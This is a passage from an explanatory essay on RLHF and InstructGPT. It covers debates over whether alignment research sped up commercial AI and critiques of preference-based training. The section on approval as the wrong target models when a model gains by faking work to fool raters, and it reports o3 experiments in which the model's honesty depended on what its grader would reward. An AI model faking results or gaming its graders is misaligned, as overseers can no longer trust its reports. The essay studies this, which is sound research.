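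Others also separate progress on current models from the larger problem. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. It lists dishonesty and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task) among the unsolved problems, and says researchers need to look beyond single conversations to systems with vast numbers of agents. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a researcher at Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but still considers the larger problem unsolved.

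The claim that alignment is cheap has held up less well than the claim that it is practical. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent, given significant investment in safety and the political will for international coordination. That is a far larger effort than adding 2 percent to a training budget, and it would still leave a high risk. InstructGPT showed that one kind of improvement was inexpensive in 2022, but that is little evidence of what it would cost to make a superhuman system safe.

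### Bringing out abilities or adding them

The training may have needed little compute because the model had little new to learn, as OpenAI implied when it said that the training "unlocks" existing abilities.

By a rough calculation, the labelers' rankings contained enough information to describe which kinds of answers people like, but much too little to teach a model French or the history of Greece. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so one ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits. Even if labelers had ranked nine answers to each of the 33,207 prompts, their rankings would total about 77 kilobytes, roughly as much as 13,000 words of plain text. The labelers' written answers added more information, but they were mostly short.

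GPT-3 also showed some ability to follow instructions before any of this training. In the LessWrong post *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, rpglover64 (2023) asked what changes inside GPT-3 when it becomes InstructGPT. One commenter replied that GPT-3 could already follow instructions, but its more general interface hid the ability. The commenter included a simple prompt that got GPT-3 to follow instructions, though after a few lines it began repeating itself and making up new questions.

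The argument from size is weaker for recent models because developers now do much more training after pretraining. Leike wrote that reinforcement learning had become "a much bigger deal" since 2022 and that its expansion was far from finished. Supervised fine-tuning has also grown, and Olmo 3's reasoning model was fine-tuned on about 180 times as many examples as InstructGPT. The information limit on rankings also doesn't apply when a model is trained on millions of problems and a program checks its answers, because the model generates much of the text it is trained on.

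Reinforcement learning has to start from something the model sometimes gets right. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, eight attempts have about an 8 percent chance of including a success to reinforce. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.0008 percent, and training on that problem alone would teach it almost nothing.

But small improvements can add up to something that looks new. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95 percent, it solves the problem 60 percent of the time. Someone who thinks training only brings out abilities the model already has could point out that the original model would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 5,000 attempts. With 30 steps, though,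 the original model would succeed about once in a billion attempts and the trained one about 21 percent of the time. For practical purposes, the trained model has gained an ability, even though the original could already do each step some of the time.

OpenAI's explanation therefore fits InstructGPT well, but it may not apply to all later training. Finding out whether it applies to a particular model requires comparing that model with its pretrained version over many attempts, on problems of different lengths.

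If the training mostly made existing abilities easier to use, the result may not concern alignment at all. Paul Christiano, a coauthor who had led OpenAI's earlier work on human feedback for language models, calls a model aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. By that definition he considers InstructGPT more aligned than GPT-3, because on many inputs GPT-3 isn't trying to do what the user wants and InstructGPT is, to the extent that it is trying to do anything. Critics reply that InstructGPT is just better at more tasks. They suspect that most of its computation still goes into predicting text, and that nobody knows what, if anything, it is trying to do.

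Labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 even though the smaller model was less capable overall, so greater general ability can't explain their preference. The training changed how the model used the abilities it had. The study counts this as alignment because it defines the term by how the model behaves, not by what it is trying to do. For a customer, the change is also a gain in capability, since the same request now produces something useful.

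Leike believes it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart, which is a more worrying reason to treat ability and behavior as separable. If a modest amount of training can get a model to use its abilities for what users want, a similar amount can probably get it to use them for other ends.

### Whether the research sped up commercial AI

A model that does what people ask is also much easier to sell. Richard Ngo, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind and joined OpenAI in 2021, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that researchers who said they were working on alignment did much to advance the race to build more powerful AI. He says that at each of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, safety-minded researchers first helped make language models larger and then used RLHF to make them usable.

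His main example is ChatGPT, which gained users faster than any earlier product and drew many billions of dollars into AI. Its direct predecessor was WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could search the web. Some researchers joined the WebGPT project because they saw it as alignment work. ChatGPT also took ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. At DeepMind, researchers presented a chatbot called Sparrow as alignment work, and it later proved important for developing Gemini. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said of that work, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

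In 2023, Christiano defended his 2017–2020 research on RLHF. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people evaluate what a model does, perhaps with help from other models, and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people can't always judge consequences and a single disastrous action may happen too quickly to correct. But he thought researchers would learn more about these failures by building the basic method than by arguing about it. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, use the same components. In debate, two models argue opposite sides so that a person can judge a question they couldn't answer alone.

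Christiano also thought the commercial effect was small. He argued that imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that other companies would have adopted RLHF anyway. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to a conversational design that anyone could use and to how much most people had underestimated language models.

Ngo rejects this, citing labelers' preference for the smallest InstructGPT over a model 100 times larger. He mistakenly describes the larger model, which was the original GPT-3, as GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning. RLHF did help, since labelers also preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only with supervised fine-tuning, but AlpacaFarm's results suggest that training on demonstrations accounts for most of the gain over a pretrained model.

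Ngo's other example is Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which he says produced "fairly unhinged" replies because it lacked RLHF. But people outside Microsoft had only guessed that it lacked RLHF, and poor supervised training may have caused the replies instead. Average preferences could also understate the value of RLHF to a company, which may care more about avoiding the few answers that make headlines than about making answers slightly better.

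The two sides also disagree about timing. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would create an "overhang", a gap between what AI could do and what people had noticed. *What just happened?* quotes his prediction that this would mean "slowing progress now but leading to faster and more abrupt change later". On this view, if investment is going to come anyway, it is safer for it to build up gradually.

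Ngo replies that progress builds on itself, so an earlier advance gives people more time to develop the next one. The overhang argument requires some other limit, such as the supply of chips, to hold progress back later. He thinks researchers tended to assume that this limit lay wherever they weren't working. Even the supply of chips and data centers now looks less fixed than it did, because AI investment accounted for 39 percent of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025.

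That figure shows how much money followed, but not how much of it was due to RLHF. In early 2023, Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Oliver Habryka, one of his critics, guessed 8 to 16 weeks and also worried that more companies would join the race. Both estimated the effect of the whole product, so the effect of RLHF alone would be smaller. The evidence of 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle which guess was closer.

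RLHF was supposed to prepare for later safety methods, but according to Ngo, "To a first approximation, this next thing never came", and Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI systems. Leike's report of little progress on tasks without clear answers partly supports this. Christiano conceded that methods such as debate needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected to start working. But Anthropic succeeded in correcting the misbehavior of its 2025 models, which is the kind of benefit he hoped practical experience would bring.

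Ngo argues that researchers could justify almost anything by its supposed long-term effects, and that they rarely criticized the companies they worked for. He includes himself in this criticism, and says he once voted down a forum post about the problem because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world, and his argument about motives could be right even if the research did more good than harm. The argument is hard to test, because a sincere researcher and one who was rationalizing could have written the same paper.

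### Approval as the wrong target

The deepest objection is that RLHF trains a model to produce what people approve of, which can differ from what is good. Safety researchers worry about this most when a model is capable enough to understand how people evaluate it.

Suppose a model can do a task honestly and succeed with probability s, or fake a result that raters will catch with probability c. Approval earns 1 point, an honest failure earns 0, and getting caught costs k points. On average, faking pays better than honest work when

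(1 − c) − k × c > s

Suppose honest work succeeds 70 percent of the time and raters catch 20 percent of fakes. If each success or uncaught fake earns 1 point, faking earns 0.8 points on average and honest work earns 0.7. Deducting 1 point for each caught fake lowers the average for faking to 0.6, less than honest work earns. But on a harder task, honest work might succeed only 40 percent of the time and raters might catch only 5 percent of fakes. The penalty would then have to exceed 11 points for honest work to earn more. Because honest work succeeds less often on harder tasks and fakes are harder to catch, the incentive to fake is stronger on the tasks where people most need help.

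This doesn't prove that a model will learn to fake its work, since training may never lead it to try. But the experiments with o3, in which the model's honesty depended on what it believed its grader would reward, make the concern less speculative than it was in 2022. The improvement in Anthropic's 2025 models is more reassuring because it shows that developers can greatly reduce bad behavior once they detect it, though neither result shows what happens when they can't detect it.

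*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a summary of a 2023 survey, says RLHF offers new capabilities but faces "many old problems", which researchers in several fields had been pointing out for years. It recommends that companies disclose more about how they use RLHF, to improve their incentives and help outsiders hold them accountable. Some problems have partial remedies, such as correcting a reward model's preference for long answers or letting raters see how a decision turned out, but others come from the method itself, and more careful work won't remove them.

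A reward model that gives every answer a single score can't always represent what most raters prefer. Suppose a third of raters rank three letters, from best to worst, as formal, friendly, brief. Another third rank them friendly, brief, formal, and the rest rank them brief, formal, friendly. Two thirds of raters then prefer formal to friendly, two thirds prefer friendly to brief, and two thirds prefer brief to formal. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, because the formal letter would have to score higher than itself. The best the reward model can do is give all three letters the same score, which wrongly predicts that raters are evenly split on every pair. Hiring more raters with the same mix of preferences doesn't help, though training a separate model for each group could.

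*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a more basic criticism in its critique of preferences, which is that approaches such as RLHF represent what people care about as a ranking of options, without recording the reasons behind it. One of the paper's core contributors is Ryan Lowe, InstructGPT's corresponding author, who later joined the Meaning Alignment Institute.

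They argue that a ranking mixes values with impulses, addiction, fashion and social pressure. Someone who puts their career before their relationships produces the same ranking whether they are ambitious or afraid of disappointing their parents. A ranking also can't show why a person values honesty, for example because it makes trust possible, and a model would need that reason to apply the value in an unfamiliar situation. When one group ranks free speech first and another ranks protection from harmful speech first, their disagreement looks like a difference in taste, although each side has reasons that the other could answer.

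People who defend relying on preferences can correct those preferences, for example by ignoring choices people make under the influence of addiction or by asking what they would want if fully informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that these corrections depend on judgments that can't be derived from preferences, such as what counts as addiction or full information. Even choosing which comparisons to show people requires some idea of what values are. For example, to find out whether someone has integrity, a researcher has to know to ask about a conflict between keeping a promise and avoiding trouble.

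Edelman and colleagues don't think written principles solve the problem either. Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec describe values in ordinary language, but they rely on a language model to interpret them and don't specify what may count as a value. Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick models of value", which would structure values to include the reasons for them and how they connect to one another. *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of a user who asks an assistant for help with their health. An assistant built this way would understand that the user values the joy of being active, and wouldn't simply try to make them live as long as possible.

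But someone has to decide which desires count as real values, and people who enjoy what others call an addiction may resent the result. Edelman and colleagues compare their proposal to grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what people say. This is only partly reassuring, because a system that doesn't count someone's wish as a value can affect their life far more than grammar does. They also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. RLHF has faults, but it produced a model that thousands of customers could use.

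There is also evidence that better preferences can partly answer the criticism. The shopping assistant trained on simulated outcomes also learned from ratings, and it served its customers well. This approach works when people recognize a bad outcome once they see it. It helps less when pressure has changed what people want, which is the case that most worries Edelman and colleagues.

Lowe's later work also questions the goal of following the user's or operator's intentions, even when a model learns them well. Lowe, Edelman and colleagues wrote in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 workshop paper, that even an AI perfectly aligned with someone's intent "will lead to dangerous outcomes" if the institutions around it are misaligned with people. The longer version from December 2025 says more cautiously that such a system "can lead to bad outcomes" when its operator's goals conflict with those of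 others. Both versions call for full-stack alignment, which means aligning institutions and AI systems together.

An assistant that follows the company's intentions more skillfully could make it harder for the subscriber to cancel. A remedy might have to come from consumer law or from paying the company differently. For example, *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* imagines a fitness provider that earns money from its members' lasting vitality rather than their membership fees.

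The 2022 study already mentioned customers whose goals conflict with their users' well-being, and Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their technique could align a model with a specific group of people for a specific application. Lowe's later position therefore doesn't contradict the result he helped to produce, but treats one of the study's caveats as the main problem. Full-stack alignment has not yet been put to the kind of test that InstructGPT passed, since its authors have proposed a research program but have not reported a general-purpose model trained this way.
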